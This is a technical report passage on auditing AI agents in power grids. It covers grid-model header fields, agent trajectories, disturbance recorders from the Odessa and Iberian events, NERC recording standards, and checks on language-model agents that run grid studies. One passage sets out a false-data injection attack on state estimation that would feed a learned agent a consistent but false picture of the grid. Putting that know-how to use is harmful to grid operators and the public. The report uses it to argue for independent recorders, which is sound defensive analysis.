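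The dependency field in a file's header lets a reader trace a result to its inputs. A power-flow solution depends on the topology used to calculate it, and that topology depends on the equipment model. However, ENTSO-E treats these references as guidance, so users may combine files whose references do not match, and the software should tell users about any missing references. The header therefore lists the files that the sender used, but a recipient could have run the calculation with others. To show what happened in a particular safety check, the grid operator also has to record which files its own software loaded.

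The identifier is a unique code that software assigns to a model, not a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents, so if someone edited a value and kept the old identifier, the header would not reveal the change. A fingerprint of the whole file would detect the edit, but it could also raise false alarms, because CGMES allows software to rearrange a file's contents without changing the identifier. An archive could avoid these by putting the objects into a fixed order before calculating the fingerprint.

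Difference files save space but make the record harder to reconstruct. IEC (2021) includes a sample header for a difference file that depends on another difference file and replaces a third. To rebuild the complete model, an engineer has to find the last full version and apply every later change in order, which could be impossible if even one file is missing.

Reading the header doesn't require a particular supplier's product. Jamgotchian's *Class FullModel* documents a software class in the open-source PowSyBl library that returns all eight fields in the table.

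### The newer header and the W3C vocabulary

ENTSO-E's 2024 specification lists 34 header fields in its tables, two of which come from PROV-O, the World Wide Web Consortium's (W3C) vocabulary for describing where data came from. One gives the time when the software wrote the model to the file. The other, wasGeneratedBy, points to the activity that produced the model.

In the samples, that activity is a general entry in a shared list, such as a day-ahead step in building the common grid model. The list can distinguish the first coordination run of a day from the second, but Monday's and Tuesday's files would point to the same entry, so an auditor has to combine the entry with the file's times to work out which calculation produced the data. This is adequate for sorting files but would not be enough to identify one decision by an agent that acts every five minutes.

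The earlier edition had already deprecated six other PROV-O terms. Most have simple replacements. For example, the term for the responsible organisation is now "publisher", and the term linking a revision to its original is now "replaces". One deprecated term let a company that modified another company's model point back to the source, which would have helped with edits made during merging. A general "source" field remains and could serve the same purpose.

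The loss of the application software field is more serious. In the earlier edition, this field gave the name and version of the program that generated the file. The 2024 tables have no such field, although data about the tool was among the more than 50 fields that ENTSO-E collected while gathering requirements. If a learned agent prepared part of a grid model, this field would have been the obvious place to identify it. According to ENTSO-E's change log, the revision aligned the header with a W3C standard for data catalogues, which may be why the field was removed.

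The newer header handles versions better. Its three-part version numbers distinguish changes that break compatibility from smaller revisions, and a separate field holds notes on what changed. Each version links to the one before. The sender deletes a version by replacing it with an empty dataset, so the deletion remains visible. The version field in the old header refers to the document, while the one in the new header refers to the model, so copying old values into the new field would change their meaning.

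### Why a trajectory is a different kind of record

The recipient of an exchanged record has a reason to check it. ENTSO-E's *Quality of CGMES datasets and calculations* (2020) covers the quality of files and calculations in the common-model process in 115 pages. Another ENTSO-E document sorts the checks into numbered levels, and the fourth level tests objects against the constraints in CIM. Under CGMES, every reference between the files has to lead to an existing object before the recipient can use the complete model. Recipients therefore tend to notice a missing file during their normal work.

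Unlike an exchanged grid model, a learned agent's trajectory has no recipient who needs it to be complete. The agent can keep working even if its log omits half the observations, and the gap may go unnoticed until an investigator asks for them. A trajectory also grows continuously, and the meaning of its values depends on the preprocessing in use, whereas an exchanged file has an issue date and a profile that fixes the meaning of each value.

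Grid models and agents' records can both contain events that never happened. A day-ahead grid model is a forecast, and its scenario time shows this. An agent's trial simulations are also forecasts, but they come from the same program as its real observations and may have the same timestamp. Unless the software labels each value as measured, estimated or simulated, a later reader could mistake a rejected option for something that happened on the grid.

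A less obvious difference is that the agent partly determines its own future observations. Let $w_t$ stand for weather, demand and other outside influences, and let $F$ describe how the grid responds. With the earlier notation for the agent's rule $\pi_v$ and the measurement chain $g$,

$$s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t,\ \pi_v(o_t),\ w_t\big), \qquad o_{t+1} = g(s_{t+1}) + e_{t+1}.$$

The next observation therefore depends on the version $v$ as well as on the weather, so two versions running through the same day would produce different data. If one version opens a coupler whenever a line reaches 95% of its limit, its trajectory will contain many hours with the coupler open and almost none with the line at 97% and the coupler closed. The simulated controllers described earlier would produce similarly lopsided records, because they concentrated most of their actions on a few substations or layouts.

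An engineer who wants to know how often the line would overload without the agent would find few relevant cases in the trajectory. A new agent trained on the data would also have few examples of the conditions its predecessor avoided. Storing another year of data from the same agent wouldn't solve this, because it would add more of the same situations.

### One line's current in both records

In the first section's example, opening the coupler cut line A's current from 960 to 850 amperes. The same example shows how the two records come to differ. Suppose that, the evening before, the grid operator had also sent its neighbours a model for 14:30 the next day.

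That model need not store line A's current directly, because software can calculate it from the state variables and the equipment file. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the voltages at the two ends, as complex numbers that include their angles, and $r$ and $x$ are the line's resistance and reactance, then

$$I \approx \frac{|V_1 - V_2|}{\sqrt{3}\,|r + jx|}.$$

This leaves out a small current that charges the line. One sample line in CGMES has a resistance of 1.07 ohms and a reactance of 34.29 ohms, so a voltage difference of 55.25 kilovolts gives a current of 930 amperes.

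| Time | Exchanged model for 14:30 | Agent's trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 the day before | 930 A, coupler closed | No entry |
| 14:05 | No change | Observation: 960 A, stored as a loading of 0.96 |
| 14:05 | No change | Trial of another action: 1,010 A, rejected |
| 14:05 | No change | Trial with the coupler open: 840 A, proposed to staff |
| 14:10 | No change | New observation: 850 A |
| 14:20 | New version: 845 A, coupler open | Further observations, all with the coupler open |

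At 14:10 the exchanged model still shows a closed coupler and 930 amperes. It is an accurate record of what the operator expected the evening before. To update it, the operator sends a new file of operating assumptions with the coupler open, along with a new solution. These get new identifiers and supersede the old files, while the equipment file keeps its identifier because the hardware hasn't changed.

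The agent's record has four values for line A within five minutes, but only 960 and 850 were measured. A careless database query could return all four. The trajectory does explain the decision, though, because it shows that the agent tested two actions and chose the one with the lower predicted current. A neighbouring operator that received the new model would learn that the coupler was open, but not why, or that a learned agent had proposed opening it.

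The superseded forecast is still worth keeping. Once the coupler is open, nobody can measure what line A would have carried with it closed. The old figure of 930 amperes is an estimate of that current, and it did not come from the agent. It is a day old and could easily be wrong by 50 amperes, but an investigator can use it to assess the agent's claim that the switching was necessary.

### Is there a field for what an agent received?

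The CGMES header has no such field, and none of the nine profiles is intended for the inputs to a decision. The specifications use "agent" for the organisation responsible for a model. The closest header fields are "source", which points to data the file derives from, and "used settings", which can point to the settings of a power-flow calculation. An operator could use "source" to link to a stored observation, but the specification doesn't describe what that observation should contain.

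IEC 61850, the family of standards for data and communication in substations, covers data produced closer to the moment of action than the exchanged grid models. A measured value in this format has a quality flag and a timestamp, which make it good evidence of what the substation device reported. The value may still differ from what the agent observed, because estimation, selection and scaling happen after the device reports it.

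An IEC 61850 command includes the ordered value, its originator, a sequence number, a time, and settings for tests and checks. The originator consists of a category and an identifier. The categories distinguish a person at a remote control centre from an automatic function there, so the record could show that software ordered a switching action. But the command has no field for the observation behind the order. In most of the deployments described earlier, staff approve an agent's proposal and send the command themselves, so the originator is a person and the agent does not appear in the command.

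*Towards Cyber-Physical Cognition* (Sankaranarayanan, Mandulak and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the two families of standards. It describes physical equipment with CIM and communication equipment with IEC 61850 and the security standard IEC 62351, then links each electrical node to the remote terminal unit that monitors it. The linked data can be queried for information that neither description provides alone, such as which loads depend on poorly secured devices. In tests on simulated grids of up to 118 nodes, queries took milliseconds, even after six successive changes to the data.

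They intend the result partly for AI dispatch agents, which would consult it as a description of the grid. None of the 14 questions in their main test is about what an agent observed or did at a particular time. An investigator could use the links to find the device behind a suspicious reading, but would need a separate record to tell whether that reading reached the agent.

### Extending the standards or linking a separate record

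The case for an extension is that operators already have the identifiers, software and checking procedures. ENTSO-E lets senders add their own fields to the header without invalidating the file, and the authority that governs an exchange can make an optional field compulsory. If the software field were restored and made compulsory, every operator in the common-model process would have to state which program and version prepared its file.

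Under CGMES, however, a receiving program ignores any extension that the standard doesn't define and uses the rest of the file. In a later draft of the standard, ENTSO-E adds that software need not import or re-export data from profiles not listed in the header. An agent's observation stored in an extension could therefore be lost the first time another company opens and saves the model. A change to the common header also affects every program that imports or exports these files, which helps explain why operators are slow to adopt new versions.

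The format is also poorly suited to an agent's data. Under the draft, developers should avoid difference files that contain only tiny numerical changes. That is sensible for engineers exchanging a grid model, but a change in the last digits of an observation can reverse an agent's decision close to a threshold. Storage is a weaker objection because the increase is manageable. One value takes 50 bytes in ENTSO-E's sample text and 4 in a compact database, so the 1,221-value observation from the previous section would grow from 1.4 to about 18 megabytes a day, excluding identifiers.

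Confidentiality is a stronger reason than file size to leave an AI agent's full record out of the exchanged grid model. A neighbouring operator needs the expected position of a switch, but it has no obvious need for every rejected action or for observations that reveal weak points in the network. The grid operator could keep a separate record and show it to an investigator without sending it to everyone who receives the model.

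Sankaranarayanan and colleagues keep their physical and communication data in separate layers so that engineers can check each against its own standard. A separate record for agents makes sense for the same reason. Their final layer would be unsuitable, however, because it merges each electrical node with its monitoring device into a single entity. An observation has to remain distinct from the line it describes, because an investigator may be looking for the difference between the two.

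The stronger option is a separate record with a small extension to the exchanged file. The header would gain the software version and a link to the agent's record. That record could contain:

- the observation exactly as the agent received it, with CIM identifiers for the equipment
- a label on each value showing whether it was measured, estimated or simulated
- the identifier of the agent's manifest, covering its weights, preprocessing and action list
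- the identifiers of the grid-model files that the safety check loaded
- the action, the staff's response and the IEC 61850 command that followed.

Under ENTSO-E's newer packaging rules, an investigator could receive an agent's observation together with the relevant grid model. A package can contain any kind of file as long as a manifest describes it, and it can include related data for secure systems that cannot access outside sources. The operator would have to keep superseded models for as long as the agent's records, because a safety check cannot be repeated from a link to a deleted model.

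## Disturbance recorders after grid failures in Texas and Spain

An exchanged grid model contains what an operator expected, and an agent's trajectory contains what its software received and did. To find out how the grid behaved, investigators use disturbance recorders, which store voltages, currents and switch positions. The recorders take their readings from measuring transformers in substations and power plants, so the data bypass the state estimator and the agent's preprocessing. Many recorders are built into a protective relay, the device that signals a breaker to open during a fault, so they are independent of a learned agent but not of the relay.

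### Three recorders and a common clock

A sequence-of-events recorder logs the time of each change, such as a breaker opening, usually to the millisecond. A fault recorder stores voltage and current waveforms only for a short period around a trigger, such as a sudden voltage drop. A dynamic disturbance recorder runs continuously and stores calculated values, such as frequency and power, many times a second. It is often a phasor measurement unit (PMU), which also measures the angle of the voltage wave against a shared clock.

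Their sampling rates determine what an investigator can find. In a 60-hertz grid, a fault that lasts three cycles is over in 50 milliseconds.

| Source | Values recorded during the fault |
|---|---|
| SCADA, every 4 seconds | Usually none; a 1 in 80 chance of one |
| SCADA, every second | Usually none; a 1 in 20 chance of one |
| PMU, 30 values a second | One or two |
| Fault recorder, 16 samples a cycle | 48 |

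Comparing recordings from different places also requires accurate clocks, which substations generally set by satellite. A clock error of one millisecond shifts a 60-hertz wave by

$$0.001 \times 60 \times 360° = 21.6°.$$

An error of that size hardly matters for putting breaker operations in order, but it makes comparisons of voltage angles useless, so PMUs need clocks accurate to within tens of microseconds.

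After the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, investigators found that many of the recorded times were wrong. Some clocks had never been set to a national time standard, and some computers had fallen behind and stamped events late. Investigators had to reconcile the entries before they could separate causes from consequences. In the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, the alarm software stalled at about 14:14. Staff received no alarms as high-voltage lines disconnected over the next two hours, so even a perfect record of their screens would have shown little sign of trouble.

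The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout recommended synchronised recorders. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has since required them at selected locations under its PRC-002 standard. Fault recordings must have at least 16 samples per cycle, and recorder clocks must be within two milliseconds of universal time.

Fault recordings normally travel in COMTRADE, a format that the engineering association IEEE first published in 1991 so that one company's software could open another's files. The data file contains mostly whole numbers. A configuration file names each channel, gives the sampling rate and start time, and supplies two constants, $a$ and $b$, that turn a stored number $x$ into a physical value:

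$$\text{value} = a x + b.$$

With $a = 0.04$ and $b = 0$, a stored value of 12,000 means 480 amperes. The switching controller's scaled observations depend on similar constants. COMTRADE includes its constants in the record, but a controller's developers may keep theirs in a separate program.

### A short fault and 1,112 megawatts of lost solar power

*Odessa Disturbance* (2021), by NERC and Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, investigates an event for which these records were badly needed. At 11:21 on 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired plant near Odessa and caused a short circuit. Protection cleared the fault within three cycles, and the plant lost 192 megawatts. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then cut their output by 1,112 megawatts, and wind plants cut theirs by 36 megawatts.

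The controls and protection at these solar plants reduced their output, mostly in the inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current. The fault had not disconnected any of the plants from the grid. An inverter observes its surroundings and acts in milliseconds without human approval, so investigating one raises many of the same problems as investigating a learned agent, even though the inverter contains no trained model.

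The investigators asked each affected plant for its most detailed data. Adding up their plant-by-plant results gives the following picture:

| Best data listed for the plant | Output lost | What the investigators established |
|---|---|---|
| Waveforms from individual inverters | 205 MW | The inverters raised their own voltage past a trip threshold |
| Waveforms at the grid connection | 364 MW | A cause for each plant, although some voltages at the inverters had to be inferred |
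| PMU data | 417 MW | Fault codes explained 389 MW; the other 28 MW remained unexplained |
| One value every one or two seconds | 92 MW | Fault codes and a relay's recording explained 69 MW; the other 23 MW remained unexplained |

The remaining 34 megawatts came from plants that had each lost too little for a detailed review.

The first row comes from two neighbouring plants with the same model of inverter and the same connection point. One lost 152 megawatts and the other 53. Both plants had the same voltage at the shared connection, so measurements from a recorder there could not explain the difference. PMU data showed the voltage falling to 0.8 of normal and then rising to 1.08, which should not have tripped anything. Waveforms from the inverters showed much higher voltages at their terminals. The inverters had responded to the fault by supplying reactive current to support the voltage.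 When the voltage recovered, they kept supplying that current for a moment, which raised the voltage at their terminals above 1.3 times normal, and they shut down.

This was the only facility that could supply waveforms from inverters that had tripped. Manufacturers told investigators that by default their inverters do not record waveforms for "minor faults" such as overvoltage, although an owner can ask for this. The equipment could therefore have stored the most useful evidence, but most plants had not turned this function on. A grid operator that installs a learned agent with the supplier's default logging could easily lack similar evidence after a failure.

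Fault codes explained the largest loss, 389 megawatts, without inverter waveforms. Those inverters shut down when the voltage angle jumped by more than a set limit, for example 10 degrees. But the codes were incomplete. At one site, 80 of 83 inverters logged this cause and the other three logged nothing. At a smaller plant, only 17 of 26 logged a cause.

A third plant lost 28 of its 180 megawatts, which staff attributed to six of its 90 inverters going idle. If the inverters were of similar size, those six would account for only about 12 megawatts. The cause remains unknown, and staff told the investigators that they lacked "enough knowledge on site at these facilities to get the data needed".

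### When a device acts on a false measurement

The 17 inverters that logged a cause at the smaller plant all recorded "grid underfrequency". Staff said the trip setting involved was 58.2 hertz, but the grid's frequency never fell below about 59.8 hertz. The code probably gave the actual reason the inverters tripped but misdescribed the grid, so an investigator who treated it as a measurement would have looked for a frequency collapse that never happened.

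Engineers could explain a similar error at another plant because the relay had saved the waveforms. The relay measured 56.9 hertz and disconnected 25 inverters, because it was set to do so below 57.5 hertz with no delay. The grid was still close to 60 hertz at the time of the fault and reached its lowest frequency 3.3 seconds later. The engineers repeated the relay's calculation and found that it had correctly applied its method, which measures frequency over three cycles.

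A simplified calculation shows how a correct method can give such a wrong answer. Suppose the relay works out the frequency from how far the wave's angle advances during a window of length $T$. If the fault suddenly shifts the angle by $\Delta\varphi$ degrees, the relay interprets the shift as a change in frequency of

$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\varphi}{360° \times T}.$$

Over a three-cycle window, which lasts 0.05 seconds, a backward phase shift of about 56 degrees would lower the frequency reading from 60 to 56.9 hertz. A single shift leaves the window after three cycles. The relay's manufacturer recommends waiting at least five cycles before tripping, by which time the reading would have recovered.

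In the notation used earlier, the actual frequency of 59.8 or 60 hertz is part of the state $s_t$, the measured 56.9 hertz is the observation $o_t$, and disconnecting the inverters is the action $a_t$. Investigators could find the fault because they had evidence for all three. The independent frequency record showed that the measurement was wrong, and the relay's recording showed how the error arose. Without the relay's recording, they would have known only that the relay had tripped when it should not have.

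NERC and Texas RE also suggest that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, consider requiring filtered recordings in a format such as CEV, one relay manufacturer's format, in addition to COMTRADE. A filtered recording contains values the relay has already processed, so it is closer to what the relay used for its decision. COMTRADE can also carry processed values, but only if someone chooses to export them, so the format alone does not determine which stage of the data is recorded.

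### What only the inverter makers could explain

The 1.3 threshold was hard-coded, and plant staff could not see or change it. It was separate from the voltage settings they used to show compliance with NERC's rules. It applied to the wave's instantaneous peak rather than the average those settings used, so a spike lasting a few milliseconds could trigger it. Staff could therefore give an auditor an accurate list of every setting they could see, and the list would not include the threshold that had shut down the plant.

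Some plants also supplied unexpected reactive power after their inverters had stopped. At one plant, it rose from about 9 to 16 megavars. The manufacturer explained that, to reduce wear on the circuit breaker, its inverters block their electronics without opening the breaker, which leaves capacitors connected to the grid. ERCOT had not known about this. The capacitors' size supports the explanation because it closely matched the reactive power that the investigators expected from the affected plants.

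The maker of the inverters that tripped on angle jumps had said that owners could not adjust the relevant settings and that existing plants could not be corrected. But one plant's operator worked with the company and disabled the angle-jump trip function on all 83 of the plant's inverters by June 2021. The company's engineers may have found a new method, or the earlier answer may have been wrong. Either way, a plant owner with no means of checking the earlier answer would have had to accept it.

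A supplier can also leave the market. One manufacturer, whose inverters accounted for 9% of the lost solar output, no longer makes large inverters. The solar plants that use them may run for many more years, and people who understand the fault codes will become harder to find.

Most plants told the investigators that they planned no corrective action, and several said their equipment had "operated as designed". On 4 June 2022, another fault near Odessa led to a loss of 2,555 megawatts, 1,711 of them from solar plants. NERC and Texas RE investigated again and found some of the same problems. Missing data alone is unlikely to explain the repetition, since the first investigation had already identified the causes of most of the lost output. But plants that cannot diagnose their own equipment are unlikely to repair it before the next fault. Even a repair may only reveal another problem. One plant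 whose inverters were being updated tripped on an angle jump in May 2021 and on excess current in a smaller event that June.

### The new recording rules and their deadlines

PRC-002 was written when large conventional generators dominated the grid. NERC responded to the solar failures with a separate standard, PRC-028, for inverter-based plants, such as solar, wind and battery plants. A March 2024 draft of NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) revises PRC-002 to exclude these plants, since the new standard covers them. Conventional generators and substations stay under PRC-002.

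NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* (PRC-028-1) is intended for evaluating how plants behave during disturbances and checking the models that represent them. It covers inverter-based plants in the bulk electric system, NERC's category for the main high-voltage grid, as well as those outside it that total at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. The 50-megawatt plant with 26 inverters was exempt from NERC's requirements in 2021, but the standard would now cover a plant of that size on its 69-kilovolt line.

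PRC-028-1 took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Blake Ianni of Texas RE in *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*, but owners have longer to comply. *What You Need to Know About PRC-028-1*, a summary by the training company HSI, gives some of the deadlines, including full compliance by 1 January 2030 for plants operating by May 2026 and within 15 months for later ones. Requirement R8 has earlier deadlines of 1 January 2026 for plants in the bulk electric system and 1 April 2027 for the others. Plant owners should check HSI's dates against the official plan, since they come from a commercial source.

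NERC's *Consideration of Directives from FERC Order 901* (2024) says that FERC, the US energy regulator, asked for the new standards to be enforceable "well in advance of 2030". It also describes a process for extending the deadline for owners of existing plants who cannot install the recorders in time. The standard is in force as of October 2026, but investigators can't assume that an older solar plant has the recorders, so a failure in 2027 like the one at Odessa could leave some of the same gaps in the data.

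NERC and Texas RE found that audits under the old rule on voltage and frequency protection, PRC-024-3, checked plants' documents and not their performance, so plants could pass and still trip during ordinary faults. In July 2025, FERC approved the rule's retirement along with new standards that set performance requirements (Federal Register, 2025). The standard for inverter-based plants, PRC-029-1, takes effect on 1 October 2026, according to Ianni. Auditors can enforce its requirements only with recordings of what a plant did, so it depends on PRC-028.

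Storage time can be as important as sampling. PRC-002 has required owners to keep recordings retrievable for ten days. ERCOT's interim report on the May 2021 event was published about seven weeks after the fault, so an owner who waited for it before saving the waveforms could have lost them without breaking the ten-day rule. A grid operator therefore needs to save the relevant recordings, and the agent's records for the same period, as soon as it notices a disturbance.

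### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply. The investigating panel had 45 members from transmission operators and regulators when it published its factual report that October, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025). It had 49 members by the time of its final report in March 2026.

The panel had to work across companies and countries. Its factual report covers events in Spain, Portugal and France from 09:00 onwards. A passage reproduced in WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* says the report is based on the "most reliable data made available" to the panel. The experts had no recorders of their own and relied on what others had measured and agreed to provide.

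Investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including oscillations, differing voltage-regulation practices, and gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power. ENTSO-E (2026) describes fast voltage increases and generators disconnecting one after another. The decisive phase, from the first large loss of generation to the collapse, lasted about half a minute. In that time, SCADA readings every four seconds would have provided only seven or eight values for each measured point.

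The trade site Digital Substation reports that there were too few phasor measurement units (PMUs) to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout. This is a secondary account of a 472-page report, but it is consistent with ENTSO-E's recommendations for better monitoring and closer data exchange.

The other gap was in the local distribution networks. In the minute before the first large generator loss, the panel identified 208 megawatts of smaller wind and solar generation that had disconnected. It also found that the networks' net demand had risen by about 317 megawatts. Net demand $N$ is what customers use, $D$, minus what small local generators such as rooftop panels produce, $G$:

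$$N = D - G, \qquad \Delta N = \Delta D - \Delta G = 317 \text{ MW}.$$

Rooftop solar panels could have shut down, customers could have used more power, or both. A meter at the substation, however fast or well synchronised, measures only the difference between customers' consumption and rooftop generation. To separate the two, investigators would have needed records from the solar inverters or from customers' meters.

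Recorders used to audit a learned agent have to be close enough to the equipment it controls to distinguish the agent's effect from other changes on the grid. If the agent orders a battery to discharge and a recorder covers only the substation where the battery connects, a change in nearby demand could hide the battery's failure to respond.

### Checking an agent against an independent recorder

In the running example, opening the coupler cut the current in line A from 960 to 850 amperes. A sequence-of-events recorder could confirm when the coupler opened, and a dynamic disturbance recorder could show the current falling immediately afterwards. A fault recorder would probably store nothing, because a planned switching operation does not look like a fault. The dynamic disturbance recorder, which records continuously, is therefore the most useful of the three for ordinary agent decisions.

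The timing supports the claim that the switching caused the drop but can't prove it, because demand might have fallen at the same moment. An engineer can test the claim by running the grid model with the coupler open and again with it closed, using the recorded demand both times.

The recorder can also expose the frozen meter on line B, which reported 800 amperes while the line carried 920. Writing $y_t$ for the independent measurement and $o_t^B$ for line B's current in the agent's observation, the investigator calculates

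$$d_t = o_t^B - y_t = 800 - 920 = -120 \text{ amperes}.$$

A difference of a few amperes is normal, because the devices have limited accuracy and may have taken their readings a few seconds apart. NERC and Texas RE found small discrepancies of this kind between SCADA and plant data in Texas, partly from different scan rates. A gap of 120 amperes suggests a frozen reading if the gap changes with the true current while the agent's value stays at exactly 800.

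An attacker can make a false measurement much harder to notice. A state estimator normally finds bad readings by checking how well they fit the grid model. In a simplified linear version, the readings are $z = Hx + e$, where $x$ is the state, $H$ describes the network and $e$ is measurement error. The estimator calculates $\hat{x}$ and examines the mismatch $r = z - H\hat{x}$. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who adds $Hc$ to the readings, for any chosen $c$, shifts the estimate to $\hat{x} + c$ and leaves the mismatch unchanged:

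$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r.$$

The false readings agree with one another, so they pass the check. A learned agent using them would receive a plausible but false picture of the grid, and a replay would reproduce its decision exactly. The attack is difficult to carry out on a real grid because it requires knowledge of the network and control of enough meters.

An independent recording breaks this consistency unless the attacker has altered it too. The recorder should therefore send its data by a different route from SCADA and store them where a SCADA account cannot change them. Complete separation is rarely possible. If the recorder and the SCADA meter share a measuring transformer, a fault in the transformer will give both the same wrong value. Comparing the currents at the two ends of the line would usually reveal the error.

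But no recorder on the grid can show what the agent received. If an independent recorder measured 920 amperes, the agent may have received a false reading of 800 and made a reasonable choice, or received the correct reading and made a bad one. Only a stored observation can show which happened, just as the relay's saved waveforms explained its reading of 56.9 hertz. The observation should include the time of each measurement as well as the time of the decision. Otherwise, an investigator could compare readings taken at different times and mistake a change in the current for a false reading.

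### Testing vendor independence

The Texas plants owned their inverters and usually had some data, but staff at many of them could not explain what had happened. A grid operator is independent of its vendors only if its own staff can export, decode and interpret the record, and the Odessa investigation found problems at each step.

| Stage | What happened in Texas | Equivalent question for a learned agent |
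|---|---|---|
| Export | Staff at one plant did not know how to get the data; most inverters had not saved waveforms | Can staff retrieve every observation and action for a chosen hour? |
| Decode | Standard formats covered waveforms, while fault codes often had no accompanying measurements | Can they restore the units, equipment names and times of the agent's scaled inputs? |
| Interpret | A hidden threshold and an unexpected blocking function required the manufacturers' help | Can they run the recorded version and identify every rule that could replace or block its action? |

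A grid operator can turn this into a drill. An engineer picks one of the agent's past decisions at random and has one working day to explain it without calling the supplier or using its cloud service. The explanation should include the observation, the version, the action and the measured effect, and a second engineer should be able to reach the same result from the exported files. The operator should include some decisions in which the agent did nothing, since default logging is most likely to omit those.

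Some systems will pass only some of the stages. A plant whose staff could export and decode a COMTRADE file but didn't know about the 1.3 threshold would pass the first two stages and fail the third. A controller such as the one trained in Grid2Op could pass all three if the operator holds the weights and the surrounding software. An agent that runs on a developer's servers may fail at interpretation even with a complete log, because the developer can withdraw the version that made the decision.

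Manufacturers can fairly object to the third stage because they know their equipment best, and publishing every control rule could help competitors or attackers. Their explanations were valuable in Texas, and the investigators thanked them for their help. It is also unrealistic to expect every solar plant to employ an inverter designer.

This is a good reason to consult the supplier, but the operator should still be able to proceed without the supplier's help. The operator can accept confidentiality terms and still insist on a list of every condition that can trip the equipment or override an agent, with the thresholds. It can also ask that a third party hold the software and documentation in case the supplier closes. The operator should always be able to export and decode the records, because neither requires trade secrets about how the product makes its decisions. It is best to run the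 drill before signing the contract, using a sample record from the supplier.

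## A language-model agent that runs grid studies

A language-model agent that runs grid studies usually affects the grid only through an engineer who relies on its figures. An auditor therefore has to trace a figure in a report back through the model's text, the simulations and the grid files. The text is the difficult part because it often can't be reproduced.

### From a request to a simulation

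RTE's engineers run studies to find out whether the French network can withstand planned outages, equipment failures and changes in demand. They prepare data, run simulations, read the results and often start again with new assumptions. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes how agents could do much of this work.

In Picault and Goubet's design, a planning agent divides the engineer's request into steps, and the engineer approves the plan. Other agents carry out the steps by calling simulation tools, and the engineer reviews the results before a new round of work. The agents call the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic. Each call contains the name of a tool and its inputs, and the tool returns a structured result. Picault and Goubet's server, pypowsybl-mcp, offers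 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network, changing it and testing outages. A conventional program called a solver solves the network equations.

One sample request is for an N-1 analysis of the effect of disconnecting line 171 in a 118-node grid. An engineer could read this as a request to simulate the loss of line 171 alone, or to take line 171 out and then test the loss of each remaining line. The second study could easily find overloads that the first would miss. The record should include the approved plan because it shows which study the agent set out to run.

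Most MCP servers treat each call as independent, but a line that the agent removes in step two has to stay out in step five. The RTE server therefore keeps the network model in memory under a session number. To interpret a log entry such as "run power flow", an auditor needs every earlier change in the session, because those changes determine which version of the network the server used. The model in memory is lost when the server restarts, so the grid operator has to save the calls or export the network before then.

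An outage study can produce more results than a language model can process at once. The server removes limit violations that it classes as non-binding and combines other results, and the agent can ask for the details. The agent observes this shortened result, not the solver's full output. If a report misses an overload, an investigator needs both the shortened result and the full output to tell whether the filter removed the overload or the model left it out.

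The tool most useful to an auditor exports the study as a standalone Python script, which lets another engineer repeat the calculations without the language model. The script does not show who approved the study or which alternatives the agent considered, so it can't replace the rest of the record.

Picault and Goubet report that an agent completed a multi-step N-1 analysis in preliminary tests on standard grids and on networks of the size RTE operates. They give no success rates and plan to measure performance later. They say developers should build several features into the architecture, including audit logs.

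In *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, Etingov and Biswas (2026) connected agents to PSS®E, a commercial simulator. From one request, an agent set up a ten-second simulation of a Texas test grid, applied a fault at 5 seconds, cleared it at 5.3 seconds and exported the voltages and frequencies. The agents follow "skills", which are text files with instructions for a type of study. One skill specified how to convert frequency into hertz for plotting. A mistake in that file would make every frequency plot wrong even if every simulation were correct, so the skill files have to be treated as part of the agent's version. Etingov and Biswas did not systematically repeat their runs, so it is not known how often the same request would lead to the same study.

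### Checking the work behind an answer

A correct number is weak evidence that an agent ran the correct study, because a language model can recall published results for standard test grids or make a lucky guess. Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) therefore graded the agent's work as well as its answers in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*. Their system, Grid Agents, helps engineers assess applications to connect new generation or demand. Its study agent, Grid Studio, chooses and interprets the simulations, while established solvers produce every number. Studies pause at decision points, and named people sign off on the decisions.

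The team collected 519 tasks from eight published families of tests, on networks of 4 to 9,241 nodes. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a given operating condition on a 14-node grid with one generator out of service, then report the voltage at node 9. To pass, its answer had to be within 0.001 of 0.904925, measured as a fraction of the normal voltage. The graders also replayed its tool calls to check that:

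- the generator was out of service
- every stated demand and setting was in force
- the solver ran after the last change
- the agent had changed nothing else.

A replay of this kind repeats only the tool calls. Nobody has to run the language model again.

The overall score gives these checks half of the weight:

$$E = 0.25\,\bar{c} + 0.25\,A + 0.5\,P,$$

where $\bar{c}$ measures how close the answers are, $A$ is the share that are correct, and $P$ is the share that are correct and rest on verified work. A system that always gave the right answer but could never show its work would score 0.5.

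Grid Studio passed the full check on 516 of the 519 tasks. Without tools, the language model GPT-6.1 sol correctly answered about 21 of the 71 tasks that required rebuilding an operating condition, but the graders could verify its work on only three.

The 516 is not a reliable forecast of Grid Studio's performance on real applications. Its developers ran the evaluation, wrote 130 of the questions and extended its tools when a test required a study that the tools did not cover. Each task ran once, and none was a multi-stage study. The developers do not name the language model that Grid Studio uses. The result is better evidence for the checking method, because replaying tool calls can distinguish a correct study from a correct guess.

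The tests ran with the system's memory switched off. In ordinary use, the memory stores facts, methods and lessons from earlier work. A person has to approve any change to the memory that would affect other people, but a change that affects only one engineer may not need approval. Two engineers could therefore ask the same question and get different studies, so a record of a real study should include the memory's contents when the study ran.

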